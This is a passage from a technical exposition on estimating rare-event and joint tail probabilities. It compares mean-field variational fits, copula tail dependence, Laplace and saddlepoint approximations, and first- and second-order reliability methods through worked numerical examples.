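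If the fitted variance is divided by the exact variance along each principal axis of the posterior, the ratios always average exactly 1, so an underestimate along one axis requires an overestimate along another. In the two-parameter example, the ratio is 0.1 for the sum of the parameters and 1.9 for their difference.

The overestimate occurs where the data are most informative. Data reduce the posterior variance most along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and the mean-field fit spreads some of that reduction over directions about which the data provide little information. Odgers and colleagues prove that, for new inputs distributed like the training inputs, the average predictive variance is at least as large under the mean-field fit as under the exact posterior.

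In their extreme case, all inputs lie on a single line at an angle to the coordinate axes. As the number of parameters grows, the fitted predictive variance approaches its prior value, as if there were no data. Suppose there are 1,024 parameters, the prior variance is 1, and the data reduce the exact variance along the line to 0.01. The fitted variance is then 0.91. For a test input of length 1 on the line, the exact posterior gives a probability of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ that the regression function is more than 0.5 above its mean, whereas the fit gives 0.30.

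The theorem does not make mean-field predictions safe, because it concerns an average over familiar inputs, and rare harm may well come from unfamiliar ones. Odgers and colleagues compared the two kinds of input by multiplying all the fitted variances by a temperature $T$ and finding the value that best matched the exact predictions for each. Across several regression data sets, the best $T$ was below 1 for familiar inputs and always higher for unfamiliar ones, often above 1. In the two-parameter example, correcting the sum requires $T = 10$ and correcting the difference requires $T = 0.53$, so no single temperature corrects both.

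The evidence beyond linear models is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues trained two neural networks on the same data, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider predictive intervals than the one with 16. Without the exact posterior for these networks, we can't tell how much of the extra width is error.

Choosing a model's settings with the ELBO can add further error. Harvey and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, cite earlier work in which this led to models that underfit because of the mean-field restriction.

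### A theory of which summaries are accurate

Plummer (2026), in *Functional Bias and Tangent-Space Geometry in Variational Inference*, tries to predict which posterior summaries a variational fit distorts. Let $q$ be the reverse KL fit, $p$ the posterior, and $\Delta = \log(q/p)$. For any function $g$ of the parameters, such as the indicator of an event,

$$E_p[g] = E_q\left[g\, e^{-\Delta}\right] = E_q[g] - E_q[g\,\Delta] + \text{remainder}.$$

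The tangent space of the family is the set of directions in which a small change to the fit's parameters can move its log density. No small change to the parameters lowers the divergence at the best fit, so $\Delta$ is uncorrelated under $q$ with every function in the tangent space. The leading error $-E_q[g\,\Delta]$ therefore comes only from the part of $g$ outside that space.

For a mean-field family, the tangent space consists of sums of functions that each involve one block. The variance of a single parameter lies inside it, and a product of two parameters has a part outside. Plummer uses a joint tail event as an example. Take the event that $X$ and $Y$ both exceed $a$, and suppose that each does so with probability $r$ under the fit. The part of the indicator outside the tangent space is

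$$\left(\mathbf{1}\{X>a\} - r\right)\left(\mathbf{1}\{Y>a\} - r\right).$$

Plummer concludes that mean-field fits may represent separate tail probabilities accurately while distorting joint ones.

The two-parameter example contradicts the claim about separate probabilities. The leading error for a single tail is zero, but the remainder alone makes the fitted probability too low by a factor of $10^{13}$.

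Plummer also states a large-sample theorem under which the error for sums of single-block functions becomes negligible compared with $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The proof overlooks the shrunken variances. If the posterior covariance is $\Sigma/n$ and the fitted covariance is $V/n$, the leading error is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(H\,(\Sigma - V)\right),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$. The proof treats this as zero because $H$ has no entries linking different blocks. But the diagonal entries of $\Sigma - V$ are not zero. For the squared distance of one parameter from its mean, in the example with correlation 0.9, the error is $0.81/n$.

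The omission also affects Plummer's explanation of errors in sums, where he attributes the leading error to products of different parameters. In the example, the fitted variance of the sum is 3.42 too low. Missing covariance accounts for 1.8 of this, and underestimated variances of the individual parameters account for the other 1.62. For the difference, the two errors have opposite signs, so the fitted variance is only 0.18 too high.

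A correlation of 0.9 is a severe test for an expansion that assumes a small $\Delta$. With a correlation of 0.1, the reverse KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, less than for the variational fit in the running example. The fit underestimates the single tail probability by 7% at $10^{-4}$ and by 17% at $10^{-9}$, so the expansion works fairly well for each event separately.

It works less well for the joint event, even at this low correlation. The leading term is easy to calculate because $\Delta$ is a constant minus $\rho xy/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

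| Probability that both exceed 3.72 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL fit | $8.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{-35}$ |
| Fit plus leading correction | $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-33}$ |
| Exact | $4.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |

At a correlation of 0.1 the leading term accounts for about 40% of the error. At 0.9 it accounts for practically none.

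Plummer's bound on the remainder suggests why rare events are difficult. It is a constant times the standard deviation of $g$ under the fit, times the average of $\Delta^2$. For an event with fitted probability $r$, that standard deviation is about $\sqrt{r}$, so the bound on relative error grows like $1/\sqrt{r}$. With a correlation of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the remainder could be about 100 times the fitted probability and still satisfy the bound. The theory identifies some of the summaries that a mean-field fit distorts, but it gives little information about how large the error is for a rare event.

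### Tail dependence

The posterior in the two-parameter example is normal, so replacing the mean-field fit with a normal distribution that has a full covariance matrix gives the exact answer. Other posteriors can have the same correlation but a much higher probability of joint extremes.

The tail dependence coefficient is the limit, as the level $u$ rises to 1, of the probability that one variable exceeds its $u$ quantile given that the other exceeds its own. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* explains that the coefficient depends only on the variables' copula, which describes how their ranks are related, and not on their separate distributions. *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* (2013) calls variables asymptotically dependent if the coefficient is positive and asymptotically independent if it is zero.

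Normal variables are asymptotically independent at every correlation below 1. For a bivariate Student t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and correlation parameter $\rho$, the coefficient is

$$2\, P\left(T_{\nu+1} > \sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $T_{\nu+1}$ has a t-distribution with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. This is positive whenever $\rho$ is above $-1$. The table shows the chance that the second variable is extreme given that the first is, with a correlation of 0.9 and 3 degrees of freedom.

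| Separate tail probability | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The values in the normal column fall slowly, so asymptotic independence is compatible with strong dependence at any level that matters in practice. At this correlation, the normal copula's estimate is too low by a factor of only about four at the one-in-a-billion level.

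The error is much larger at low correlation. Two uncorrelated, jointly t-distributed variables with 3 degrees of freedom have a tail dependence coefficient of 0.12. If each exceeds its threshold with probability $10^{-6}$, both do so with probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. A normal copula with the correct correlation of zero assumes independence and gives $10^{-12}$, about 120,000 times too low.

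The difference comes from a shared scale. *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, by Demarta and McNeil, starts by constructing t-distributed variables from correlated normal variables, all multiplied by the same random factor. An unusually large factor makes all the variables extreme at once, even uncorrelated ones. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* reports that, among distributions with elliptical contours, only those with power-law tails have tail dependence.

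The running example has tail dependence for the same reason. Given the rate, two future loads are independent, but they share the unknown rate. Both exceed $x$ with probability $(10/(10+2x))^{10}$, so the probability that the second load exceeds $x$ given that the first does is

$$\left(\frac{10+x}{10+2x}\right)^{10} \;\longrightarrow\; 2^{-10} \approx 0.001 .$$

For $x = 20$, the joint probability is $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$. Squaring the posterior predictive probability of a single load gives $2.9 \times 10^{-10}$, about 360 times too low.

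Giving each parameter its own heavy tail does not create tail dependence. If an analyst fits a correlated normal distribution and then stretches each parameter with its own increasing function, the copula stays normal. A tail transform layer has this limitation when the layers before it are linear.

### Restoring the dependence

Putting the relevant parameters in one block is a partial remedy. Plummer points out that larger blocks enlarge the tangent space, so fewer summaries have a leading error. But a block's fitted covariance is conditional on all the parameters outside the block, so it can still be far too small.

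Suppose that three parameters have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the analyst puts the first two in a block. The fitted variances in the block are 0.19, compared with 0.147 without blocks, and the fitted correlation is 0.47 instead of 0.9. A value of 3.72 is again 8.5 fitted standard deviations from the mean. The block needs to include every parameter strongly correlated with those in the event.

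A full-rank normal fit estimates the whole covariance matrix, so it doesn't require choosing blocks. With 1,000 parameters, it estimates 500,500 variances and covariances, compared with 1,000 variances for a mean-field fit. It still has light tails and no tail dependence.

When a shared scale causes the joint extremes, the analyst can build the dependence into the approximation. In linear regression with the standard conjugate priors, averaging over the noise variance $\sigma^2$ makes the coefficients $\beta$ jointly t-distributed. Keeping all the coefficients in one block but treating $\sigma^2$ as independent of them gives a normal distribution for $\beta$, which loses the tail dependence. The form $q(\sigma^2)\,q(\beta \mid \sigma^2)$ keeps the dependence and, in this model, includes the exact posterior. Margossian and Saul mention similar conditional decompositions for some other models,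 as well as methods that correct a mean-field fit's variances afterwards.

Han and Yang propose a bootstrap that uses only mean-field fits. It gives each observation's likelihood a random weight, refits the approximation and records its centre. Repeating this gives independent draws that approximate the joint posterior of the model parameters, and the fits can run in parallel. Estimating a joint tail probability of $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ to within 10% by counting joint extremes among the draws would take about 2.7 million fits. A thousand fits would estimate a correlation of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.006, but calculating the joint tail probability from that correlation would require assuming a copula, such as the normal.

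Reweighting draws from the mean-field fit is impractical. In the two-parameter example, it would take about $2 \times 10^{34}$ draws from the reverse KL fit, on average, to get one in which both parameters exceed 3.72.

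## Using Gaussian, Laplace and saddlepoint approximations in the far tail

Analytic approximations estimate a tail probability with a formula, so they don't need any draws to land in the tail. The best known is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred at the posterior's mode, its highest point. The curvature of the log density at the mode determines the Gaussian's variance. In the far tail, the resulting estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Saddlepoint approximations do a similar Gaussian calculation but centre it on the threshold instead of the mode, which reduces the error to less than 0.1% in the running example.

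### Three Gaussians and a saddlepoint formula

Take the probability that the rate exceeds 3, which is $7.12 \times 10^{-6}$. There are at least three natural Gaussians to try:

- A Gaussian with the posterior's mean of 1 and variance of 0.1 puts the threshold 6.3 standard deviations out.
- The Laplace approximation for the rate uses the density $\lambda^9 e^{-10\lambda}$, which has its mode at 0.9 and a matching variance of 0.09. The threshold is 7 standard deviations out.
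- The Laplace approximation for the log rate uses the density $\exp(10y - 10e^y)$, which has its mode at 0 and a matching variance of 0.1. The threshold, $\log 3$, is 3.5 standard deviations out.

| Method | P(rate above 1) | P(rate above 3) | Second estimate divided by exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with correct mean and variance | 0.500 | $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.000018 |
| Laplace, rate | 0.369 | $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.00000018 |
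| Laplace, log rate | 0.500 | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 36 |
| Saddlepoint formula | 0.458 | $7.13 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.0007 |
| Exact | 0.458 | $7.12 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |

The two Laplace approximations to the same posterior give tail probabilities that differ by a factor of 200 million. The only difference between them is that one fits a Gaussian to the rate and the other fits a Gaussian to its logarithm. The posterior density of the rate falls roughly exponentially in the upper tail, more slowly than any Gaussian, so the first approximation gives too low a probability. The density of the log rate $y$ falls like $\exp(-10e^y)$ in the upper tail, faster than any Gaussian, so the second gives too high a probability.

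### How far out a Gaussian stays accurate

The usual justification for a Gaussian approximation is the central limit theorem or, for posteriors, its Bayesian counterpart. These results control absolute error. In the running example, the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance has an absolute error of 0.042 at a threshold of 1 and 0.000007 at a threshold of 3, but the second error is nearly as large as the probability itself.

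The first general result on relative error is in Cramér's *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, translated in 2018). Cramér considers the sum of $n$ independent variables with the same distribution, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. He asks what happens to the ratio of the true tail probability to the normal one when the threshold $x$ grows with $n$. If the variables have finite exponential moments near zero, then

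$$\frac{P(\text{standardised sum} > x)}{1-\Phi(x)} = \exp\left(\frac{x^3}{\sqrt n}\,\lambda\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt n}\right)\right)\left[1 + O\!\left(\frac{x \log n}{\sqrt n}\right)\right]$$

for $x$ above 1 and small compared with $\sqrt n/\log n$. Here $\lambda(\cdot)$ is a power series, not the rate, and its first coefficient is one-sixth of the skewness of a single variable.

The ratio therefore goes to 1 as long as $x$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/6}$. If $x$ grows faster than that and the skewness is not zero, the ratio goes to infinity or to zero, depending on the sign of the skewness. Moderate deviations are thresholds that grow with $n$ on the standardised scale, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern version in which the relative error is of order $x^3/\sqrt n$ when $x$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/6}$.

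The range over which the normal approximation is accurate widens very slowly as $n$ grows. With $n$ loads that sum to $n$, the posterior for the rate is Gamma($n$, $n$). This is also the distribution of the average of $n$ independent exponential variables with mean 1, so Cramér's theorem applies. The skewness of one exponential variable is 2, so at $x$ standard deviations above the mean the normal tail is too low by a factor of about $\exp(x^3/(3\sqrt n))$. To keep that error to 10%, the engineer needs about 500 loads for a probability of 2.5%, about 140,000 for one in a million, and about 570,000 for one in a billion.

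With only ten loads and $x = 6.3$, the running example is far outside the zone. The first term of the series multiplies the normal tail by $e^{26.7}$, which gives an estimated probability of 48. Adding the second term gives about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. Further terms don't help because the series converges only for $x$ below $\sqrt n$.

The exponent also has a closed form, which for this posterior is $n\left(z^2/2 - z + \log(1+z)\right)$ with $z = x/\sqrt n = 2$. The resulting factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, raises the normal tail estimate to $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is only 5% too high. The closed form is accurate because Cramér derived it by moving the centre of the distribution to the threshold before using a normal approximation.

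### The saddlepoint calculation step by step

The method starts from the cumulant generating function, $K(t) = \log E[e^{t\lambda}]$, whose derivatives at $t = 0$ give the mean, the variance and the higher cumulants. For a threshold $a$, the calculation has five steps.

1. Write down $K$. For the Gamma(10, 10) posterior, $K(t) = -10\log(1 - t/10)$ for $t$ below 10.

2. Solve $K'(t) = a$. Here $K'(t) = 1/(1 - t/10)$, and setting this to 3 gives $t = 20/3$. This value is called the saddlepoint.

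3. Calculate $K''$ at the saddlepoint. Here it is $0.1/(1-t/10)^2 = 0.9$.

4. Calculate two numbers:
$$w = \sqrt{2\,(ta - K(t))} = \sqrt{2\,(20 - 10.986)} = 4.246, \qquad u = t\sqrt{K''(t)} = 6.325.$$
For a threshold below the mean, $t$ is negative, and $w$ takes its sign.

5. Put them into the formula
$$P(\lambda > a) \approx 1 - \Phi(w) + \varphi(w)\left(\frac1u - \frac1w\right).$$
The first part is $1.0885 \times 10^{-5}$ and the second is $-0.3758 \times 10^{-5}$, so the estimate is $7.127 \times 10^{-6}$. The exact value is $7.122 \times 10^{-6}$.

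The formula comes from *Saddle Point Approximation for the Distribution of the Sum of Independent Random Variables* (Lugannani and Rice, 1980). It is the first term of a series, and adding the next term reduces the error in this example from 0.07% to about 0.004%.

Re-centring explains why so little information gives such an accurate answer. Multiplying the posterior density by $e^{t\lambda}$ and rescaling it gives a new distribution, called a tilted distribution. At the saddlepoint, the tilted distribution has its mean exactly at the threshold. In the running example it is Gamma(10, 10/3), with mean 3 and variance 0.9. The original probability is then

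$$P(\lambda > a) = e^{K(t) - ta}\; E_t\!\left[e^{-t(\lambda - a)}\,\mathbf 1\{\lambda > a\}\right],$$

where $E_t$ is the average under the tilted distribution and $\mathbf 1\{\lambda > a\}$ is 1 when $\lambda > a$ and 0 otherwise. This equation is exact. The factor in front, $e^{-9.01}$ or $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, contains most of the rarity. The remaining average concerns ordinary values of the tilted distribution, where a normal approximation is good. Using one gives $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as Cramér's closed form, and Lugannani and Rice's formula removes most of the remaining 5%.

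The factor in front is an upper bound on the probability, called the Chernoff bound, because the average it multiplies can't exceed 1. Here the bound is 17 times too high. Durisi and Lancho, in *Notes on the saddlepoint expansion*, compare the three approaches on the sum of 100 gamma variables, each with mean and variance 4. By direct calculation, the probability that the variables average more than 5 is $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The normal approximation gives $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ and the Chernoff bound gives $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Their saddlepoint curve is accurate over the whole range they plot.

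The saddlepoint approximation works especially well for a gamma distribution because tilting changes the distribution's scale but not its shape, so the tilted distribution is equally close to normal at every threshold. *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean* notes that the saddlepoint approximation to a density is exact, up to a constant factor, only for normal, gamma and inverse normal distributions. In the running example, this factor is 1.008 everywhere, and dividing the approximation by it gives the exact posterior.

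Other distributions give somewhat larger errors. The chapter tests the tail formula on the average of five uniform variables between $-1$ and 1. The error is at most 2.5% at the thresholds listed, and it is 0.7% at a threshold of 0.9, where the true probability is $8.1 \times 10^{-6}$.

Lugannani and Rice also show how to bound the error. For five exponential variables with a total above 10, the probability is 0.02925, the actual error is $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the bound is $2.65 \times 10^{-5}$, less than 0.1% of the probability. But calculating the bound requires a numerical search for the maximum of a complicated function, and for some distributions a second error term must be added. With four uniform variables and a probability of 0.0011, that second term was nearly half the size of the total error.

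### Two uses of Laplace's method

"Laplace approximation" can mean two calculations with very different accuracy for rare events. One replaces the posterior with a Gaussian and calculates the probability of the event from that Gaussian. The other directly approximates the integral for the probability.

Tierney and Kadane (1986), in *Accurate Approximations for Posterior Moments and Marginal Densities*, proposed the second approach for the posterior average of a positive function $g$. The average is a ratio of two integrals:

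$$E[g(\theta) \mid z] = \frac{\int g(\theta)\, p(\theta, z)\, d\theta}{\int p(\theta, z)\, d\theta},$$

where $p(\theta, z)$ is the prior times the likelihood. They apply Laplace's method to each integral separately. As *Fully Exponential Laplace Approximations to Expectations and Variances of Nonpositive Functions* (1989) explains, the important step is to move $\log g$ into the exponent before looking for the peak. The expansion of the numerator is then centred where $g$ times the posterior is largest, which for a rare event can be far from the posterior mode.

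For a load above 100, $g = e^{-100\lambda}$. On the log scale, the numerator is the integral of $\exp(10y - 110e^y)$. It peaks where the rate is $10/110$, or about 0.09, and the second derivative of the exponent there is $-10$. Laplace's method therefore gives

$$\left(\frac{10}{110}\right)^{10} e^{-10}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{10}}$$

for the numerator. The denominator is the same expression without the first factor, because it peaks at a rate of 1 with the same second derivative. The ratio is $(1/11)^{10}$, or $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$, which is exactly right. Each integral is 0.8% too low, and the errors cancel because the two integrands differ only by a shift and a constant factor.

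| Method | P(next load above 100) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian for the rate, restricted to positive values | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Gaussian for the log rate | $3.8 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Ratio of two Laplace approximations | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Exact | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The Gaussian approximation for the log rate underestimates the probability by a factor of about 10,000, and the one for the rate overestimates it by a factor of about four million. The second estimate would be even higher if it weren't restricted to positive rates, because $e^{-100\lambda}$ is enormous at negative rates. The ratio method gives the exact answer on either scale.

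Exact cancellation is special to this example, but the method remains accurate when cancellation is imperfect. Suppose the engineer wants the probability that the next two loads total more than 100. Now $g = (1 + 100\lambda)e^{-100\lambda}$, so the numerator no longer has the same shape as the denominator. On the log scale, the ratio method gives $3.9 \times 10^{-10}$, within 0.01% of the exact answer.

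The ratio method doesn't apply directly to the probability that the rate exceeds 3, because $g$ is then 0 below the threshold and the integrand peaks at that threshold. An expansion at the threshold gives an estimate of $7.3 \times 10^{-6}$. This expansion is a one-dimensional case of expanding at the most likely failure point.

Tierney and Kadane's main condition is that the prior times the likelihood has a single peak. If it has several, an optimiser may find the wrong one. In the earlier example with a small second peak at 10, the Laplace approximation at the main peak misses the second, as the reverse KL fit did.

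### Skew corrections

A Gaussian is symmetric, so one obvious improvement is to correct it for skewness. Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, multiplies the Laplace approximation by $1 + S$, where $S$ is a cubic polynomial. In one dimension, if the log posterior has third derivative $\ell'''$ at the mode $\hat\theta$,

$$S(\theta) = \tfrac16\, \ell'''(\hat\theta)\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^3 .$$

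The correction works very well for means. In the running example, it moves the mean of the rate from 0.9 to the true value of 1, and the mean of the log rate from 0 to $-0.05$, close to the true value of $-0.051$. With $d$ parameters and $n$ observations, Katsevich proves that the correction reduces the error in the mean from order $d/\sqrt n$ to order $(d/\sqrt n)^3$, apart from factors that depend on the model. The largest error in any event's probability falls to order $(d/\sqrt n)^2$.

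In the tail, the same correction can give probabilities that are far too low or even negative. On the original scale, the corrected probability of a rate above 3 is $5.3 \times 10^{-11}$, an improvement on $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$ but still 130,000 times too low. On the log scale, it is $-0.00045$. The corrected density is negative wherever $S$ is below $-1$. On the original scale, this happens at rates below 0.276, which have a total corrected probability of $-0.013$.

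$1 + S$ is the start of the series for $e^S$, so it approximates $e^S$ well only while $S$ is small. For the rate, $S$ is about 38 at the threshold, and $1 + 38$ is far smaller than $e^{38}$. Keeping the exponential wouldn't fix this, because the terms beyond the cubic are also large there, as they were in Cramér's series.

*On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference* (Katsevich and Rigollet, 2024) derives the cubic polynomial needed for a similar correction to the variational fit, but leaves the correction itself for future work. In the running example, the correction would change the fit's probability of a rate above 3 from $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $-2.1 \times 10^{-4}$.

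### What finite-sample error bounds cover

Until recently, most guarantees for the Laplace approximation held only in the limit of large samples or required conditions that many models don't meet. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior?*, give error bounds that an analyst can calculate for a particular data set without knowing the true parameter. The bounds don't require a log-concave posterior (one whose log density curves downward everywhere), and they hold even if the model is wrong. They measure error in total variation, in 1-Wasserstein distance and in a third distance, based on averages of squares, that helps to limit the error in the covariance.

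None of these error bounds controls the relative error of a small tail probability. No bound this general could do so at every threshold, because Kasprzak and colleagues apply theirs to heavy-tailed posteriors, and a Gaussian underestimates a heavy tail by a factor that grows without limit as the threshold increases.

An absolute bound also requires an enormous amount of data to be useful for a rare event. Katsevich shows that the leading term of the total variation distance is half the average size of $S$ under the Gaussian. For the log rate in the running example, this term is 0.042. With $n$ loads it is $0.133/\sqrt n$, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 18 billion loads. Katsevich also proves that accuracy in total variation generally requires $n$ to be much larger than $d^2$, so models with more parameters need even more data.

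Katsevich and Rigollet's bounds for Gaussian variational inference have the same limitation. They limit the error in the average of a function $g$ to a small quantity times $1 + \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$. For the indicator of a rare event, the variance is close to zero but the 1 remains, so the bound doesn't shrink as the event gets rarer. In their comparison, variational inference estimates means more accurately than Laplace, with an error of order $(d/\sqrt n)^3$ instead of $d/\sqrt n$, but the total variation errors of the two methods have the same order. In the running example, variational inference is also somewhat better in the tail. It overestimates the probability of a rate above 3 by a factor of 20, compared with 36 for Laplace, but neither estimate is usable.

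Some events involve only a few parameters of a large model. *Mixed Laplace approximation for marginal posterior and Bayesian inference in error-in-operator model* (Spokoiny, 2023) approximates the posterior of those parameters by a mixture of Gaussians. The error is of order $\sqrt{p^3/n}$, where $p$ is the effective number of parameters of interest, so the rest of the model affects the error much less. However, this bound also stays the same no matter how rare the event is.

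### What saddlepoint methods need

Saddlepoint methods need a cumulant generating function that is finite at the saddlepoint, so they cannot be used directly for quantities with heavy tails. Lugannani and Rice give an example in which the density falls a little more slowly than exponentially and the saddlepoint exists only for thresholds up to the mean. Kolassa notes that the saddlepoint equation may have no solution for some thresholds.

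A change of variable sometimes gets around this. In the running example, the next load has a power-law tail, so $E[e^{tX}]$ is infinite for every positive $t$. The logarithm of the load has a lighter, exponential tail, and its generating function is a combination of gamma functions:

$$K(t) = \log\Gamma(1+t) + \log\Gamma(10-t) - \log\Gamma(10) + t\log 10, \qquad -1 < t < 10.$$

Solving $K'(t) = \log 100$ numerically gives $t = 8.63$. The tail formula then gives a probability of $3.79 \times 10^{-11}$ for a load above 100, which is 1.8% too low. The posterior for the average load, $1/\lambda$, also has a power-law tail, but in that case the engineer can work with the rate $\lambda$ instead. An average load above 10 means a rate below 0.1, and the formula gives the probability of that to within 0.2%.

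For most posteriors, computing $K$ is a bigger obstacle. It requires the posterior average of $e^{t\theta}$, which at the saddlepoint depends mostly on values near the threshold, so posterior draws that don't reach that far are of little use. When the analyst estimates $K$ from draws, $K'(t)$ is a weighted average of the draws and can't exceed the largest one. The largest of 10,000 draws of the rate is typically about 2.6, and $K'(t) = 3$ then has no solution.

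Taking $K$ from a fitted Gaussian doesn't help either, because $w$ equals $u$ for a normal distribution and the formula returns the Gaussian's own tail probability. It is better to approximate the average of $e^{t\theta}$ by Tierney and Kadane's ratio, which can be used because $e^{t\theta}$ is positive. This needs only an optimisation for each $t$, and it gives $K$ exactly for the Gamma posterior.

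The tilted distribution also has to be close to normal. Sums of many variables usually satisfy this, but a posterior is generally not a sum, so the approximation's accuracy is more like that of the formula at $n = 1$. *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean* tests this case. For a skewed density with a true upper tail probability of $5.1 \times 10^{-6}$, the chapter's approximation gives $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. For a density with several peaks, the errors reach 30%.

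The saddlepoint approximation can break down at $n = 1$ when the density has several peaks, although the chapter concludes from these tests that it can't. It does so for the posterior with 0.1% of its mass in a second peak at 10. The true probability of a value above 5, halfway between the peaks, is 0.0010, but the saddlepoint formula gives 0.0076. The tilted distribution there has two separate clusters and almost no mass near its mean, so a normal approximation is poor. For a value above 8, the formula is only 7% too low because $K$ includes the second peak, which a Laplace approximation at the main peak misses.

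## Using first- and second-order reliability methods

Structural engineers have long computed small failure probabilities by finding the most likely way for a structure to fail and approximating the boundary of the failure region at that point. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary with a flat surface, and the second-order reliability method (SORM) also allows for its curvature. Like the saddlepoint approximation, both methods approximate around the rare event instead of the centre of the distribution. They need an optimiser but no random draws, so the amount of computation depends little on how rare failure is. But Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)* points out that FORM gives no measure of its own accuracy.

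### From a limit state to a reliability index

FORM takes five steps.

1. Write a limit-state function $g$ of the uncertain inputs, such as loads and strengths, that is negative when the structure fails.
2. Transform the inputs to independent standard normal variables. An input $x$ that is independent of the others and has distribution function $F$ becomes $u = \Phi^{-1}(F(x))$.
3. Find the point on the surface $g = 0$ that is nearest the origin. The standard normal density depends only on distance from the origin, so this is the most likely failure point. Engineers call it the design point.
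4. Call its distance from the origin $\beta$, the reliability index.
5. Report $\Phi(-\beta)$ as the failure probability.

The answer is exact if the surface is flat, because failure then means that a single standard normal variable exceeds $\beta$. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) describes FORM as the most popular approach when $g$ is linear or weakly nonlinear, and *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) attributes its popularity mainly to how little computation it needs.

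The distance in step 3 replaced an earlier index by Cornell. According to Der Kiureghian's *Structural and System Reliability*, Cornell's 1969 paper laid the foundation for probabilistic design codes. Cornell's index is the mean of $g$ divided by its standard deviation. As *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains, this amounts to replacing $g$ with a linear function around the inputs' means. The result depends on how the engineer happens to write $g$.

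An example in Broccardo and Royset's *Beyond the Design Point* shows the difference. A structure's strength and load are both lognormal, with means of 60 and 19.56 and standard deviations of 15% and 30% of those means. If $g$ is strength minus load, Cornell's index is 3.76 by direct calculation, which corresponds to a failure probability of $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$. If $g$ is the logarithm of strength minus the logarithm of load, failure is the same event, but the index is 3.49 and the probability is $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Hasofer and Lind proposed the distance to the design point in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974) because it doesn't change when the engineer rewrites the failure criterion. In this example, it gives the correct index, 3.49, for both forms of $g$.

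The design point also shows how failure is likely to happen. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), a study of soil slopes, the design point has a weak zone below the slope face where cohesion is 72% of its mean. FORM gave failure probabilities between 0.107 and 0.130 with three approximations of the slope model, and all three fell inside the Monte Carlo interval. This is a mild test of the method because failure was common, with the design point only about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean.

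### Correcting for curvature

SORM multiplies the FORM estimate by a factor for each direction along the boundary. Breitung derived the correction in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* (1984). In the form that *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (2020) gives, it is

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \Phi(-\beta) \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} (1 + \beta\kappa_i)^{-1/2},$$

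where $n$ is the number of inputs and the $\kappa_i$ are the principal curvatures of the boundary at the design point. In this convention, $\kappa_i$ is negative when the boundary bends toward the origin, which brings more of the failure region close to the origin and raises the probability. It is positive when the boundary bends away.

To derive the factor, we rotate the axes so that the design point lies on the first one. Near that point the boundary is approximately $u_1 = \beta + \tfrac12\sum_i \kappa_i v_i^2$, where the $v_i$ are the other coordinates. Given those coordinates, failure has probability $\Phi(-\beta - \delta)$ with $\delta = \tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i v_i^2$. For large $\beta$ and small $\delta$, this is close to $\Phi(-\beta)\,e^{-\beta\delta}$. Averaging $e^{-\beta\kappa_i v_i^2/2}$ over a standard normal $v_i$ gives $(1+\beta\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$.

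Suppose that failure occurs when

$$u_1 > 5 - 0.05\,(u_2^2 + u_3^2 + \dots + u_{11}^2).$$

The nearest failure point has $u_1 = 5$ and every other input at zero, so $\beta = 5$ and FORM gives $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Differentiating the boundary twice gives a curvature of $-0.1$ in each of the ten other directions. SORM multiplies the FORM estimate by $(1-0.5)^{-1/2} = \sqrt2$ for each of these directions, or $2^5 = 32$ in total, which gives $9.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

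The sum of ten squared standard normals has a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Writing $f_{10}$ for its density, the exact probability is a one-dimensional integral:

$$\int_0^\infty f_{10}(s)\; \Phi(-5 + 0.05 s)\; ds \approx 6.7 \times 10^{-6}.$$

| Method | Failure probability | Divided by exact |
|---|---|---|
| FORM | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.043 |
| SORM | $9.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.37 |
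| Saddlepoint formula | $6.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.00 |
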